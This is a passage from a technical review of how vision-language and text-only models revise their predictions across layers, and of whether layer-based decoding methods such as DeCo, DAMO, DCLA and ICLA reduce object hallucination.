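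Objects that the model named in a caption but denied when asked directly are candidates for late reversal, since the model could tell that they were absent. Those it confirmed look more like persistent errors. This split is only suggestive, because a direct question can bring out a different answer from the one the model was computing when it wrote the caption. The split also doesn't show at which layer the wrong object takes over. But it doesn't depend on interpreting intermediate layers, and it suggests that neither late reversal nor persistent error accounts for nearly all hallucinations.

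### Why the depths disagree

The depths in these studies range from an eighth of the way through the network to almost the end.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Where they read it | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | First lead of the wrong concept, with the lens | Run on a written caption | 12% (median) |
| Bendre and colleagues | Presence of the object, with a probe | End of the question | 25% (layer 8) |
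| Bendre and colleagues | Coming "yes" error, with a probe | End of the question | 38% (layer 12) |
| Wang and Lai | Hallucinated or real object, with a probe | First token of the object word | 40–60% (best layers) |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Lead of a true word over the wrong one, with the lens | Just before the object word | 63–88% (layers 20–28) |

Much of the disagreement over depth comes from the tools used to measure it. A probe can learn any pattern in the hidden state that helps its prediction. The logit lens only applies the model's output projection, so it misses information that only later layers convert into a preference for a word. Probes should therefore tend to give earlier depths than the logit lens.

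Bendre and colleagues used both the lens and the probe on the same model. With the lens, they measured how far "yes" led "no" at each layer, once with the clean image and once with a noisy version. For hallucinated answers, the lead differed between the two images by an average of only 0.19 on a log-odds scale over layers 0 to 12. So the lens showed almost no effect of the image up to the layer where the probe could already predict the error. The difference peaked at 17.88 at layer 19 and fell to 3.32 at the output. That fall may not reflect a large late revision, because the scale of the lens's raw scores drifts with depth, as Fan and colleagues point out.

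The token position at which the hidden state is read also matters. Wang and Lai found that middle layers worked best on all four models they tested, but their probe reads the hidden state at the object word's own first token, which the model computes after it has chosen that token. Their result therefore shows where a mismatch between the word and the image is easiest to detect, not where the wrong word took over. In the paper by Wang, Chen and colleagues, the probe reads after the object word and the lens reads before it. They attribute the different layers in their two experiments to differences in set-up, without singling out the reading position.

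Lens readings can also differ depending on what counts as taking over. Suppose a model is about to write "dog" although the image shows only a bench, and its states go through these stages:

- At layer 10, a probe can predict that the model will name an absent object.
- At layer 18, the lens gives "dog" 5%, "bench" 3% and "large" 20%.
- At layer 29, "dog" has 60% and is the top-1 token for the first time.

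In the same computation, the wrong object takes over at layer 10 when measured with the probe, at layer 18 when we compare the two objects, and at layer 29 when we follow the top-1 token. Wang, Chen and colleagues compare the two objects, so they can count a true word as leading even if it is never the top-1 token, which is what Shoby and colleagues would record.

A correct object word may lose probability in the last layer for reasons unrelated to hallucination. Wang and Lai cite earlier work which found that object words are most prominent a few layers before the end, while the last layer favours function words such as "the" or "of". A fall in the probability of "umbrella" is therefore good evidence of a reversal only if a wrong object rises at the same time, as "bird" does in the example above, and if this pattern is less common before the model outputs a correct word.

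### What each account predicts for the number of guesses

The Overthinking Score depends on the number of distinct top-1 tokens and the average entropy. A single late reversal hardly changes either. If a trace already contains 16 distinct tokens, a late switch from "bench" to "car" adds a 17th, which raises the score by about 6% if the entropy stays the same. The switch may also add some entropy, since two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69. But if four of 32 layers were split this way instead of being completely certain, the average would rise by only 0.09.

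An early error that persists adds nothing to the score. If "car" is the wrong object but leads from layer 4 onwards, the trace is as steady as it would be for a real car, so a detector that relied on the score would tend to accept the error.

If either account covered most hallucinations, we would therefore expect the score to distinguish them poorly from real objects, unless their traces also differed in some other way. Yet adding the score improved Shoby and colleagues' detector by about three points of AUC. One explanation is a third kind of error, in which no object stays the top guess for long and the wrong one is on top at the end. The "dish" example seems to be such a case, since "dish" is not yet the top guess at layer 27. The other explanation is that, however the error arises, hallucinated objects have more varied readings for reasons such as a late position in the caption.

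Shoby and colleagues' examples don't all follow one pattern. The trace for the book mistaken for a laptop changes little, which is closer to early commitment. The mix of patterns may also vary between models. Wang and Lai measured how much visual information had faded from the hidden state by the time the model reached an object word, as a sign that the language prior was overriding the image. This signal identified hallucinations with an AUC of 0.72 on LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 0.51, about chance, on Qwen3-VL-8B. The lens evidence for late reversal comes from LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, both from 2023, and newer models may fail in other ways.

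A single trace can also fit more than one account. Wang, Chen and colleagues follow only words that are still probable at the final layer, so they leave out a word like "soap" that briefly ranks first and then disappears. Shoby and colleagues count such words but don't record whether any of them names something in the image. A trace could pass through ten words, favour a true one at layer 24 and end on a false one, and each group would find its own pattern in it.

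Both studies ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO captions cut before the object word, so one set of traces could serve both analyses. Researchers could sort the hallucinated objects by whether a true object, the wrong object or neither led through the later layers, and compute the Overthinking Score for each group. If only the group where neither led scored higher than real objects at similar positions in the caption, many changing guesses would mark only that kind of hallucination. If all three groups scored higher, the extra guesses in the group where the wrong object led would have to come from earlier layers, where the lens is least reliable.

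## What happens when the layers are altered

An unclear image could cause both a change of word in the late layers and the error, and traces can't rule this out. Altering the layers avoids this problem because the model and the image stay the same and only the contribution of certain layers changes.

Experiments that alter layers can still mislead, because a change may do more than the researchers intended. A model that hallucinates less afterwards may have stopped discarding the right object, or it may just write shorter captions or answer "no" more often. Most of these researchers wanted to reduce hallucination rather than explain it, so they tested more carefully whether a change helps than why it helps.

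### Adding an earlier layer's scores to the last

Wang, Chen and colleagues had found that true words often lead between layers 20 and 28 of LLaVA-1.5-7B before a wrong word overtakes them. Their method, DeCo (dynamic correction decoding), restores part of that earlier preference. For each new token, it does the following:

1. Take the most probable tokens at the final layer as candidates.
2. Read the candidates at layers 20 to 28 with the logit lens, and choose the layer A where any of them reaches the highest probability.
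3. Add the scores from layer A to the final scores:

z = z(L) + a × m × z(A)

Here z(l) holds the scores of all vocabulary tokens at layer l before softmax, L is the last layer, and a is a constant between 0.1 and 0.6. The factor m is the highest probability at layer A, so the correction is weaker when no token has a high probability at that layer.

Suppose the image shows an umbrella and no bird, a is 0.6, and m is 0.7. The scores from layer A then have a weight of 0.42.

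| | "umbrella" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Layer A | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Corrected score | 11.4 + 0.42 × 9.0 = 15.18 | 12.0 + 0.42 × 6.0 = 14.52 |

Without the correction, the model writes "bird", which is 1.8 times as probable as "umbrella". The correction makes "umbrella" 1.9 times as probable as "bird".

The formula doesn't use any information about which word is true. If layer A had favoured the bird and the last layers had corrected this, DeCo could reintroduce the error. DeCo should therefore reduce hallucination only if the late changes it reverses are more often harmful than useful, and the trace studies did not establish whether they are.

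On 500 MSCOCO images, DeCo lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 45.0% to 37.8% when the model always chose the most probable token (greedy decoding). The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 14.7% to 11.1%. With beam search, which compares several possible continuations, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell more, from 48.8% to 33.0%. Under greedy decoding, that share also fell for three other models, by 3.8 points (Qwen-VL) to 17.6 points (InstructBLIP).

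The choice of layers matters, at least roughly. When the researchers tested windows of four layers, they found a substantial benefit from layers 20 to 28 but little from layers 1 to 16 or 29 to 32. The last four layers probably help little because their scores resemble the final ones, and adding scores that rank the words in the same order doesn't change which word scores highest.

The exact layer seems less important. In a test on 200 images, the researchers randomly shifted DeCo's chosen layer by up to five layers. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucination rose from 38.8% to 42.2%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this difference could be chance, although the shifted version did worse on all four models. For InstructBLIP, the share rose from 39.3% to 45.6%, still far below the unaltered model's 58.8% on the larger set. Much of the benefit may come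 from mixing in any layer from this region, rather than from finding the one where the right word's probability peaks.

Zhou, Zhang and Chen (2025) object in *Extracting Visual Facts from Intermediate Layers for Mitigating Hallucinations* that a word's probability can peak in the middle layers because the text suggests the word. In one of their examples, the correct word is "motorcycle", but the probability of "truck" peaks at layer 24 with or without the image. DeCo could choose that layer and strengthen the error.

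Their variant, EVA, runs the model a second time without the image and chooses the layer where the two distributions differ most. It also adds the difference between the two sets of scores to the correction. On POPE, EVA reached an F1 of 87.1 with LLaVA-1.5 under greedy decoding, against 86.7 for DeCo. The difference was larger for MiniGPT-4 when it sampled at random from the most probable tokens (74.7 against 63.8). This suggests that a layer's confidence does not reliably show whether its top-ranked word comes from the image, though the problem is minor for LLaVA-1.5.

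### Fewer true objects

DeCo could also lower both CHAIR measures just by shortening captions, and the table of its CHAIR results doesn't include caption lengths. However, Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER, which measures coverage, the share of the objects in an image that a caption mentions.

| Decoding | Hallucinated share of objects | Captions with a hallucination | Coverage |
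|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8.2 | 34.3 | 48.9 |
| Greedy with DeCo | 6.6 | 28.1 | 47.5 |
| Beam search | 7.1 | 32.4 | 50.7 |
| Beam search with DeCo | 6.3 | 25.1 | 46.8 |

Coverage falls in both cases. From these averages, we estimate that LLaVA-1.5 names about 9 hallucinated objects for every 100 true ones under greedy decoding. With DeCo, it names about 7 hallucinated objects and 97 true ones, so the captions lose roughly three true objects for every two hallucinated ones. With beam search, they lose more than five true objects for each hallucinated one.

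Deleting objects at random would remove between 11 and 13 true objects per hallucination, far more than DeCo does, so DeCo is selective. Cutting off the end of a caption is also selective, though, and DeCo's effect in one of the paper's examples looks much like that. InstructBLIP describes a red chair with a horse on it in 112 words, and the second half adds several people and some cars. With DeCo, the description is 76 words long and mentions no people or cars.

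The loss of true objects with DeCo is small under greedy decoding, but it means that part of the improvement in CHAIR may come from captions that describe less. GPT-4o also rated some models' captions as slightly less detailed with DeCo. To separate this effect from DeCo's other effects on hallucination, one could cut the unaltered captions to the same length as DeCo's and compare the hallucination rates.

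### Smoothing the updates

DeCo adjusts only the final scores. DAMO, from Wang, Gu and colleagues, changes the hidden states themselves, so later layers receive a different input. Instead of adding each layer's update f(h(l)) directly, it adds a running average v of the updates:

v(l+1) = b × v(l) + (1 − b) × f(h(l))

h(l+1) = h(l) + v(l+1)

The idea comes from momentum, a technique that smooths successive steps in the training of neural networks. Suppose the updates have been moving the state towards the right answer by an average of 1 unit per layer, and the next layer would move it back by 3. With b at 0.2, the state moves back by 2.2 instead of 3 (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2).

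Wang, Gu and colleagues tested where this smoothing should start, using LLaVA-1.5 and MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. MME's ten perception tasks, which include counting and reading text in images, are worth up to 2,000 points in total.

| First smoothed layer | MME score |
|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1491.71 |
| 0 | 1230.53 |
| 10 | 1214.76 |
| 16 | 1505.89 |
| 18 | 1488.36 |
| 20 | 1490.47 |
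| 22 | 1501.80 |
| 24 | 1508.39 |
| 28 | 1490.76 |

Smoothing every layer lowers the score by 261 points, while smoothing only from layer 24 onward raises it by 17. Less change between layers is therefore not always better, because the model needs its early updates in full. Starting at layer 10 does about as much damage as starting at layer 0, while starting at layer 16 does none, so most of the harm seems to come from smoothing layers 10 to 15. If the model is still combining information from the image in those layers, we would expect large changes there during normal processing.

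DAMO uses a trigger in place of a fixed starting layer. At each layer, it computes the change in the next-token distribution, d(l) = p(l) − p(l−1), and a running average of these changes:

t(l) = 0.7 × t(l−1) + 0.3 × d(l)

Smoothing starts when the cosine similarity between d(l) and t(l) falls below a threshold, −0.3 for LLaVA-1.5, and continues to the last layer. The threshold is meant to detect when the predictions start to move against their previous trend.

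As published, this rule can miss the sharpest turns, because the trend t(l) already includes 30% of the newest change. In a simplified example that uses only the probability of the right word, that probability has been rising by an average of 0.10 per layer. If it now falls by 0.20, the new average is 0.07 − 0.06 = 0.01. The change is negative and the trend is still positive, so smoothing starts. If it instead falls by 0.40, the new average is 0.07 − 0.12 = −0.05. The change and the trend are then both negative, so smoothing does not start.

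With the trigger, LLaVA-1.5 scored 1515.89 on MME, a gain of 24 points, 15 of them from reading text. Its score for judging whether an object is present rose from 190 to 195, but that task has only 60 questions, so a single corrected answer can make this difference. On POPE's MSCOCO questions, accuracy rose by 0.3 points on the random subset, 0.5 on the popular subset and 0.7 on the adversarial subset. Another model, mPLUG-Owl2, gained more, with increases of 100 points on MME and 2.5 on POPE's adversarial subset.

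Stronger smoothing was harmful even with the trigger. DAMO raises b to 0.2 at layers that meet the trigger condition. Raising b to 0.4 instead lowered LLaVA-1.5's score to 1384.66, and raising it to 0.6 lowered the score to 1186.75. The updates DAMO weakens must therefore also contain information necessary for correct answers.

Caption length can't explain the POPE and MME results, because the answers are single words. For the same reason, these results are little evidence of how often DAMO prevents an invented object in a caption. On LLaVA-Bench, a small set of open-ended questions graded by GPT, DAMO's score for detailed descriptions rose from 70.33 to 75.87, so the answers show no sign of having become less informative.

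### Pulling each layer towards the previous ones

Tang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations via Inter-Layer Consistency Aggregation in Large Vision-Language Models*, propose a related method called DCLA. For each layer l, it computes a weighted average r(l) of the hidden states from all earlier layers. If the layer's own state differs too much from this average (a cosine similarity below 0.74), DCLA mixes the two:

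new h(l) = 0.82 × h(l) + 0.18 × r(l)

DCLA's stated aim is to let later layers recover correct information from earlier ones. But the weights fall by a factor of e, about 2.7, with each step back, so the previous layer makes up about 63% of the average and the one before it 23%. A layer ten steps further back contributes almost nothing. If r(l) were exactly the previous layer's state, the formula would reduce the current layer's update by 18%. DCLA therefore mostly limits large changes between layers, much like DAMO.

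Tang and colleagues also applied the correction to fixed ranges of layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, without the similarity test.

| Corrected layers | MME score |
|---|---|
| None | 1491.56 |
| 1–16 | 1516.93 |
| 1–20 | 1515.55 |
| 1–24 | 1511.45 |
| 1–28 | 1514.87 |
| 1–32 | 1404.00 |

These results complicate DAMO's findings. Correcting only the first half of the network raised the score by 25 points, although smoothing from layer 0 or 10 onwards had lowered DAMO's score by more than 250. Including the last four layers lowered the score by 111 points, even though late reversals should do harm there. One possible reason is that the last layers also put the hidden state into a form the output projection can use, so restraining changes there disturbs both right and wrong answers. It seems unsafe to label early changes useful and late ones harmful on the basis of one method.

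With the similarity test, DCLA scored 1520.14 on MME, 29 points above the unaltered model. The score for object presence stayed at 190, and most of the gain came from text, colours and positions. On adversarial POPE questions about MSCOCO images, accuracy rose from 79.77% to 80.70%. Three other models gained between 0.7 and 6.4 points on MME.

### Do the gains hold up?

Tang and colleagues also ran DAMO on their four models. It helped LLaVA-1.5-7B but lowered the MME scores of the other three by 30 to 57 points. One of these was mPLUG-Owl2, for which Wang, Gu and colleagues had reported the gain of 100. Even unaltered, mPLUG-Owl2 scored 1337.66 in one paper and 1459.54 in the other. This gap is larger than the effect of any of these methods, so details such as the wording of the prompt may matter more than the change to the layers.

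DeCo's results on POPE have a similar problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that DeCo raised LLaVA-1.5's average F1 across three subsets from 82.2 to 86.7 under greedy decoding. But in both the DAMO and DCLA papers, the unaltered 7B model's F1 scores average 86.1 over the same subsets. Against that baseline, DeCo's gain would be 0.6 points instead of 4.5.

*Self-Correction Inside the Model* (Fu, 2026) reports a third set of measurements with the same baseline. DeCo lowered LLaVA-1.5's average F1 from 86.1 to 85.4 and its MME score from 1484 to 1456, while DAMO raised the MME score by 11 points. None of these re-runs used CHAIR, so they neither confirm nor challenge the strongest evidence for DeCo, which is the fall in hallucinated captions.

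Fu's main claim is that newer models no longer show a clear overthinking pattern. She inspected many errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found no consistent trend in how the probabilities changed across layers. She gives no counts, so it is hard to judge how completely the pattern has disappeared.

She also reports that DeCo and DAMO both lower this model's MME score from 1689 to 1681. This comparison has two weaknesses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has only 28 layers, so DeCo's usual window of layers 20 to 28 would include the last one, and Fu doesn't say whether she moved the window. If DeCo chose the last layer, it would add the final scores to themselves, which can't change their order. The two methods also have the same score, to the nearest point, on each of the ten MME tasks, which is surprising because they work so differently.

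Her own method, ICLA, leaves open which layers need correcting and learns this from data. From layer 16 onwards, a small added module compares the current hidden state with those from earlier layers, starting at layer 16. It gives each a weight w(j), which depends on how well the two match, and combines them into a correction:

o(l) = w(16) × u(16) + ... + w(l) × u(l)

new h(l) = h(l) + 0.02 × normalised o(l)

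Here u(j) is a compressed version of the state at layer j. Each token can retrieve only states from its own position in the sequence. Fu trained the module on 17,000 examples and left the rest of the model unchanged. The module has 277,000 parameters for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 105,000 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 | With ICLA | Qwen2.5-VL | With ICLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 1484 | 1499 | 1689 | 1711 |
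| POPE accuracy, adversarial MSCOCO | 79.77 | 80.13 | 83.40 | 83.97 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 59.6 | 61.9 | 87.0 | 90.2 |

On POPE, these gains amount to 11 more correct answers out of 3,000 for LLaVA-1.5 and 17 for Qwen2.5-VL. Fu also tried two simpler versions on LLaVA-1.5, one that retrieves earlier states only at the last layer and one with random links between layers. On another adversarial set of 3,000 questions, each simpler version gave about 3 more correct answers than the unaltered model, compared with 11 for the full method. These differences are too small to show that the gains come from access to the right layers.

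The extra training is another possible cause, since it may have changed the style of the answers that GPT-4o graded in LLaVA-Bench. Qwen2.5-VL's score for detailed descriptions rose from 76.0 to 85.5, so the method doesn't appear to work by making the model describe less. Training a module of the same size on the same data, but without access to earlier layers, would show how much of the gain comes from the training alone.

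### Suppressing parts of the network

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* takes a more detailed approach. Instead of applying one formula to a range of layers, the researchers tested the attention step and the multilayer perceptron of each layer separately. They put 1,000 adversarial POPE questions to each of five models and ran every question in three ways:

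- In the clean run, the model receives the normal image.
- In the corrupted run, noise in the image tokens reduces accuracy to chance.
- In the patched run, the image tokens are again noisy, but one component's output comes from the clean run.

The effect of a component is

effect = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted)

where Δ is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. A component belongs to the grounding pathway if its effect is clearly larger when the model answers correctly, and to the hallucination pathway if it is clearly larger when the model hallucinates.

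In all five models, the grounding components are mainly in the middle and later layers, while the hallucination components are mainly in the early layers and near both ends of the network. We would expect something closer to the reverse if hallucination came only from late layers overriding correct earlier ones. However, an early component might cause hallucination through later layers that build on its output.

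The researchers also report that restoring the grounding components mostly favours the correct answer on questions the model gets right and the wrong answer on questions where it hallucinates. This is partly due to the experiment's design. When the model hallucinates, the clean run itself ends in the wrong answer, so copying an important component from it will tend to push the patched run towards that answer.

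Suppression is a better test of cause. The researchers multiplied the outputs of hallucination components by a factor such as 0.25 or 0.5 and measured the effect on 400 new questions. Hallucination fell by 40% to 76%, depending on the model. In three of the models, suppressing the same number of randomly chosen components increased hallucination by an average of 3 percentage points, so merely disturbing the network does not produce the benefit. Removing the grounding components reduced accuracy to chance.

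LLaVA-v1.6 needed a more selective version. Weakening all 30 of its hallucination components lowered accuracy by 9 points, but weakening only the ten strongest cut the hallucination rate from 5.0% to 3.0% without lowering accuracy. However, an equal increase in missed objects must have offset this gain. The only possible errors on these questions are answering "yes" about an absent object and "no" about a present one, so if accuracy stays the same, any drop in the first kind means an equal rise in the second.

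The suppression may therefore have just made LLaVA-v1.6 more likely to answer "no". In any model whose accuracy fell, the new denials of real objects must outnumber the hallucinations removed. This is the yes-or-no counterpart of DeCo's lower coverage, and ruling it out would require comparing the models at the same overall rate of "yes" answers.

The components seem to affect more than one kind of question. Without further tuning, suppressing them reduced AMBER errors about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three of the models. It had little effect on questions about attributes in most models.

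### The missing test of the number of guesses

The DeCo results are good evidence that later layers contribute to some hallucinations, though shorter captions may account for part of the effect. The evidence from DAMO and DCLA is weaker because their gains are small and vary between papers.

Shoby and colleagues claim instead that going through many guesses leads to the error. For a given image and partial caption, DeCo leaves every hidden state unchanged, so the guesses (the top-1 tokens) before the last layer are the same with and without it. Only the output word can change, and the Overthinking Score stays almost the same. If hallucination falls anyway, a long series of guesses doesn't make an error inevitable. The guesses could still raise the wrong word's final score, and DeCo could then offset that increase.

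DAMO and DCLA probably reduce the number of guesses, since they weaken large changes between layers, but neither paper counts the distinct top-1 tokens with and without its method. Even if the number of guesses and the hallucination rate fell together, the altered hidden states could have caused both. None of these experiments varies the number of guesses while holding the image and the difficulty of the object fixed, and none suppresses an intermediate confounder such as "soap" to see whether "dish" becomes less likely.

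A researcher could also add a guess instead of removing one, by adding a vector to the hidden state at layer 15 to make "soap" the top-1 token and subtracting it at layer 18. The lens would then show an extra guess for three layers, but the vector's direct contribution to the final scores would cancel out. If "dish" became more probable, the layers in between must have responded to "soap".

Three kinds of vector would help distinguish the explanations. The first would insert a related word such as "soap", the second would insert an unrelated word such as "violin", and the third would be as large as the others but leave the top-1 token unchanged. If the number of guesses itself increases hallucination, "violin" should increase it about as much as "soap". If confounders are responsible, "soap" should increase it more. If the third vector increases hallucination as much as the other two, the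 cause is the disturbance to the hidden state, whatever word the lens shows.

Inserting one, two or four words would show whether the risk grows with the number of guesses, as the Overthinking Score assumes.

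## Revision across layers in text-only models

Experiments on text-only models have so far linked revision across layers to wrong answers in some cases and right answers in others, and models also revise heavily in ordinary predictions. If going through many guesses makes a vision-language model more likely to name an absent object, we might expect changing guesses to go with errors in text-only models too. This is easier to check without images, because many text tasks have one known answer and there is no blurred or ambiguous picture to interpret.

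### How much change is normal

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* provides a baseline for how often predictions change across layers. The researchers cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points, had four models predict the next token, and used the tuned lens to read the top token at every layer. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, but only about a third of the final predictions were. About 80% of these early guesses had changed by the last layer. When the first layer favoured a rare token, the guess almost always changed.

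The researchers argue that an early layer has gathered little context, so a very common word is its best guess. The tuned lens itself might have introduced a bias towards common words, so they retrained it with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common guess in the early layers.

These figures cover all predictions, right or wrong. For factual questions, the researchers kept only the correct answers. On average, a one-token answer first reached the top rank at about layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama3-8B. Even a correct answer therefore typically follows more than a dozen layers in which another token ranks first.

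The type of word also matters. Words such as "the" first became the top guess at around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at about layer 20. The objects in a caption are nouns, so we should expect other guesses to rank first for many layers before the object does, whether it is real or hallucinated.

Late changes can also be normal. On a sentiment task, the leading label in Pythia-6.9B was, on average, "positive" until the last layer. A correct "negative" answer would therefore often require a very late change, and a detector that treats late changes as warning signs would flag it.

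The researchers also compared correct answers with wrong ones that still stated a fact, such as "New York" for the capital of the United States. The first token of a multi-token answer needed more layers than a one-token answer when the answers were correct, but this difference disappeared among wrong answers. The researchers suggest that recalling a wrong fact may take less effort, which would be the opposite of overthinking. This is only a hint, because the two groups involve different facts, which may not be equally hard to recall.

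### Right answers lost to the prompt

The clearest evidence of harmful revision comes from Halawi and colleagues, who gave models up to 40 labelled examples followed by a new text to classify. The labels were either all correct or systematically wrong, for example with every positive review labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". The experiment covered 11 models and 14 datasets, with tasks such as classifying sentiment, hate speech and news topics.

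With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower when the labels were false. The model was copying the pattern of false labels rather than making random errors. On tasks with more than two labels, the false examples made it about twice as likely to choose the wrong label they suggested.

Measured with the logit lens, accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and false examples. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. On all but one dataset, stopping after layer 16 gave better results with false examples than running the full model.

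To find the cause, the researchers removed different parts of the later layers. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Parts removed | GPT-J, false labels | GPT-J, correct labels | GPT2-XL, false labels | GPT-NeoX, false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 65.5 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| Late attention | 47.6 | 64.5 | 46.1 | 44.4 |
| Late multilayer perceptrons | 38.0 | 65.8 | 42.9 | 44.8 |
| Both | 47.7 | 64.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 |

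In GPT-J, removing late attention helped almost as much as removing the late layers entirely, but it recovered only about 10 of the 28 points lost to false labels. In GPT-NeoX, no removal made a clear difference, given a standard error of about 1.5 points on each figure.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for attention heads that focus on the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text. Removing the five strongest, about 1% of GPT-J's heads, narrowed the gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9%. Removing all late attention narrowed it by about 40%, so a few heads may account for most of late attention's effect. Removing five random heads barely helped. On average, the selected heads also raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with about zero for random heads.

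This is causal evidence that late layers can replace a better answer with a worse one. But the misleading information comes from the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show that an intermediate guess such as "soap" makes the model more likely to say "dish". In captioning, the closest parallel to the misleading prompt is the text the model has already written, such as "keyboard" and "mouse" before a hallucinated "remote". The accuracy curves show only the net effect of late reversals and corrections, not how many of each occurred.

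Stopping at the layer where the curves separate improved accuracy on most datasets even when the examples were correct, so false examples can't be the whole explanation either. Halawi and colleagues suggest a mismatch between what the models learned in training and what the classification tasks require.

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, report the same pattern on their own tasks in models including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They use this pattern to protect a model from misleading prompts. The model stops at the first layer where the leading answer's probability reaches a threshold. If the probability never reaches the threshold, the model answers the question without the examples or documents in the prompt.

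Wynn and colleagues choose the threshold on calibration data so that the average loss, compared with answering the question without context, stays below a set limit. Suppose that, over 100 questions, adding the context turns 10 correct answers wrong and 8 wrong answers correct. The net loss is 2 in 100. An earlier method ignored the gains and would count the loss as 10 in 100, which leads to a more cautious threshold. They rescale the losses so that gains still count.

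On most of the classification datasets tested, a wide range of thresholds beat the full model when the examples were false. Some of these thresholds also kept at least 95% of the accuracy gained from correct examples. The safety guarantee is weaker evidence about revision, because a very strict threshold satisfies it by making the model answer almost every question without the context.

### Disagreement or uncertainty

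In the experiments with false examples, the researchers knew which prompts were misleading. Xie and colleagues tested whether disagreement between layers can warn of ordinary errors. They had Llama-2 and Mistral models write out their reasoning on four sets of true-or-false questions, then measured at the answer token how many layers agreed with the final answer. Agreement was typically lower when the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

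To test whether this is useful, they sampled 40 lines of reasoning per question and counted each one's answer as a vote. One version weighted the votes by layer agreement. Another weighted them using only the last layer, by the probability gap between that layer's two most likely tokens. The table shows the average accuracy with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

| Model | Single answer | Plain vote | Weighted by final confidence | Weighted by layer agreement |
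|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 |

The paper's reported improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 points match the gap between layer agreement and a single answer. Much of that gap comes from voting. Layer agreement scores 0.6 to 1.7 points higher than a plain vote, and only 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than final confidence. When the models split each question into simpler ones, final confidence did slightly better than layer agreement on three of the four models. The intermediate layers therefore seem to add only a little information to what the last layer provides.

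Learning a separate weight for each layer increased the gain over a plain vote to between 1.5 and 2.3 points. Weights learned on one dataset worked about as well on the other three, so the useful layers seem to be similar across these tasks.

The votes compare different answers to the same question, so the gain can't come from easy questions having higher agreement. However, disagreement between layers could be a consequence of inconsistent text rather than the source of the error. In one example, Mistral-7B had to decide whether a fictional creature called Polly was "amenable". The line of reasoning with the lowest agreement, 0.656, used a rule that wasn't in the question and reached the wrong answer, while a correct one had an agreement of 0.875. The model had already written the false step by the time the layers disagreed about the answer.

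Disagreement also tends to occur when a model is uncertain, and the two are hard to separate. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a hallucination detector that uses only uncertainty. At each layer, they apply the logit lens to the attention output, the multilayer perceptron output and the hidden state, and record the entropy of each resulting distribution. This gives 96 numbers for a 32-layer model, and a small neural network uses them to predict whether an answer is hallucinated.

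The detector reached AUCs of 81% to 94% across three models and four question-answering benchmarks. It beat ICR Probe, an earlier detector based on changes in the hidden state, by an average of 12.1 points. So entropy spread over the layers is also a strong signal in text, which supports including it in the Overthinking Score.

The researchers also tested whether a direct measure of revision adds anything. They computed each layer's Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final layer, a quantity also used to calculate settling depth. The results below appear to be for Llama-3-8B.

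| Benchmark | Divergence from the final layer | Entropy of the hidden state | All three entropies | All three entropies and divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 76.2 | 87.1 | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| SQuAD2 | 85.4 | 89.8 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| HotpotQA | 89.3 | 91.2 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| TriviaQA | 86.8 | 85.4 | 88.6 | 88.6 |

Adding each layer's divergence from the final prediction barely improves a detector that already has the entropies. When the detector gets only one number per layer, entropy also beats divergence on three of the four benchmarks. These results favour uncertainty over revision as the useful signal, but they aren't conclusive. A flat distribution is always far from a sharp final one, so the entropies already contain some information about divergence. Unlike the Overthinking Score, neither measure counts different words.

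The answers also differ from ordinary hallucinations. Yang and colleagues feed prepared answers into the model and examine its layers as it processes them, and two of the benchmarks supply both the right and the wrong answers. High entropy may then mean that the model would have been unlikely to generate the supplied answer itself. Differences in length or style could also help the detector separate right answers from wrong ones.

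One result suggests that such surface features matter. For Gemma-2-9B, the most informative single layers on HaluEval and SQuAD2 were near the very start of the network, and the entropy of one such layer gave AUCs of 70% and 75%. The model is unlikely to have compared several candidate answers that early. On the other two benchmarks, the best layer was close to the end.

### Late settling in correct solutions

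In long mathematical solutions, more revision across layers is associated with success. Chen and colleagues studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They measured revision with the deep-thinking ratio, the share of a text's tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of the layers.

The experiment used 25 solutions per question from eight model variants, on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. Solutions with a higher ratio of late-settling tokens were more often correct. The correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and only two were negative. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on the AIME 2024 problems, the correlation was −0.657, meaning that solutions with a higher ratio tended to do worse.

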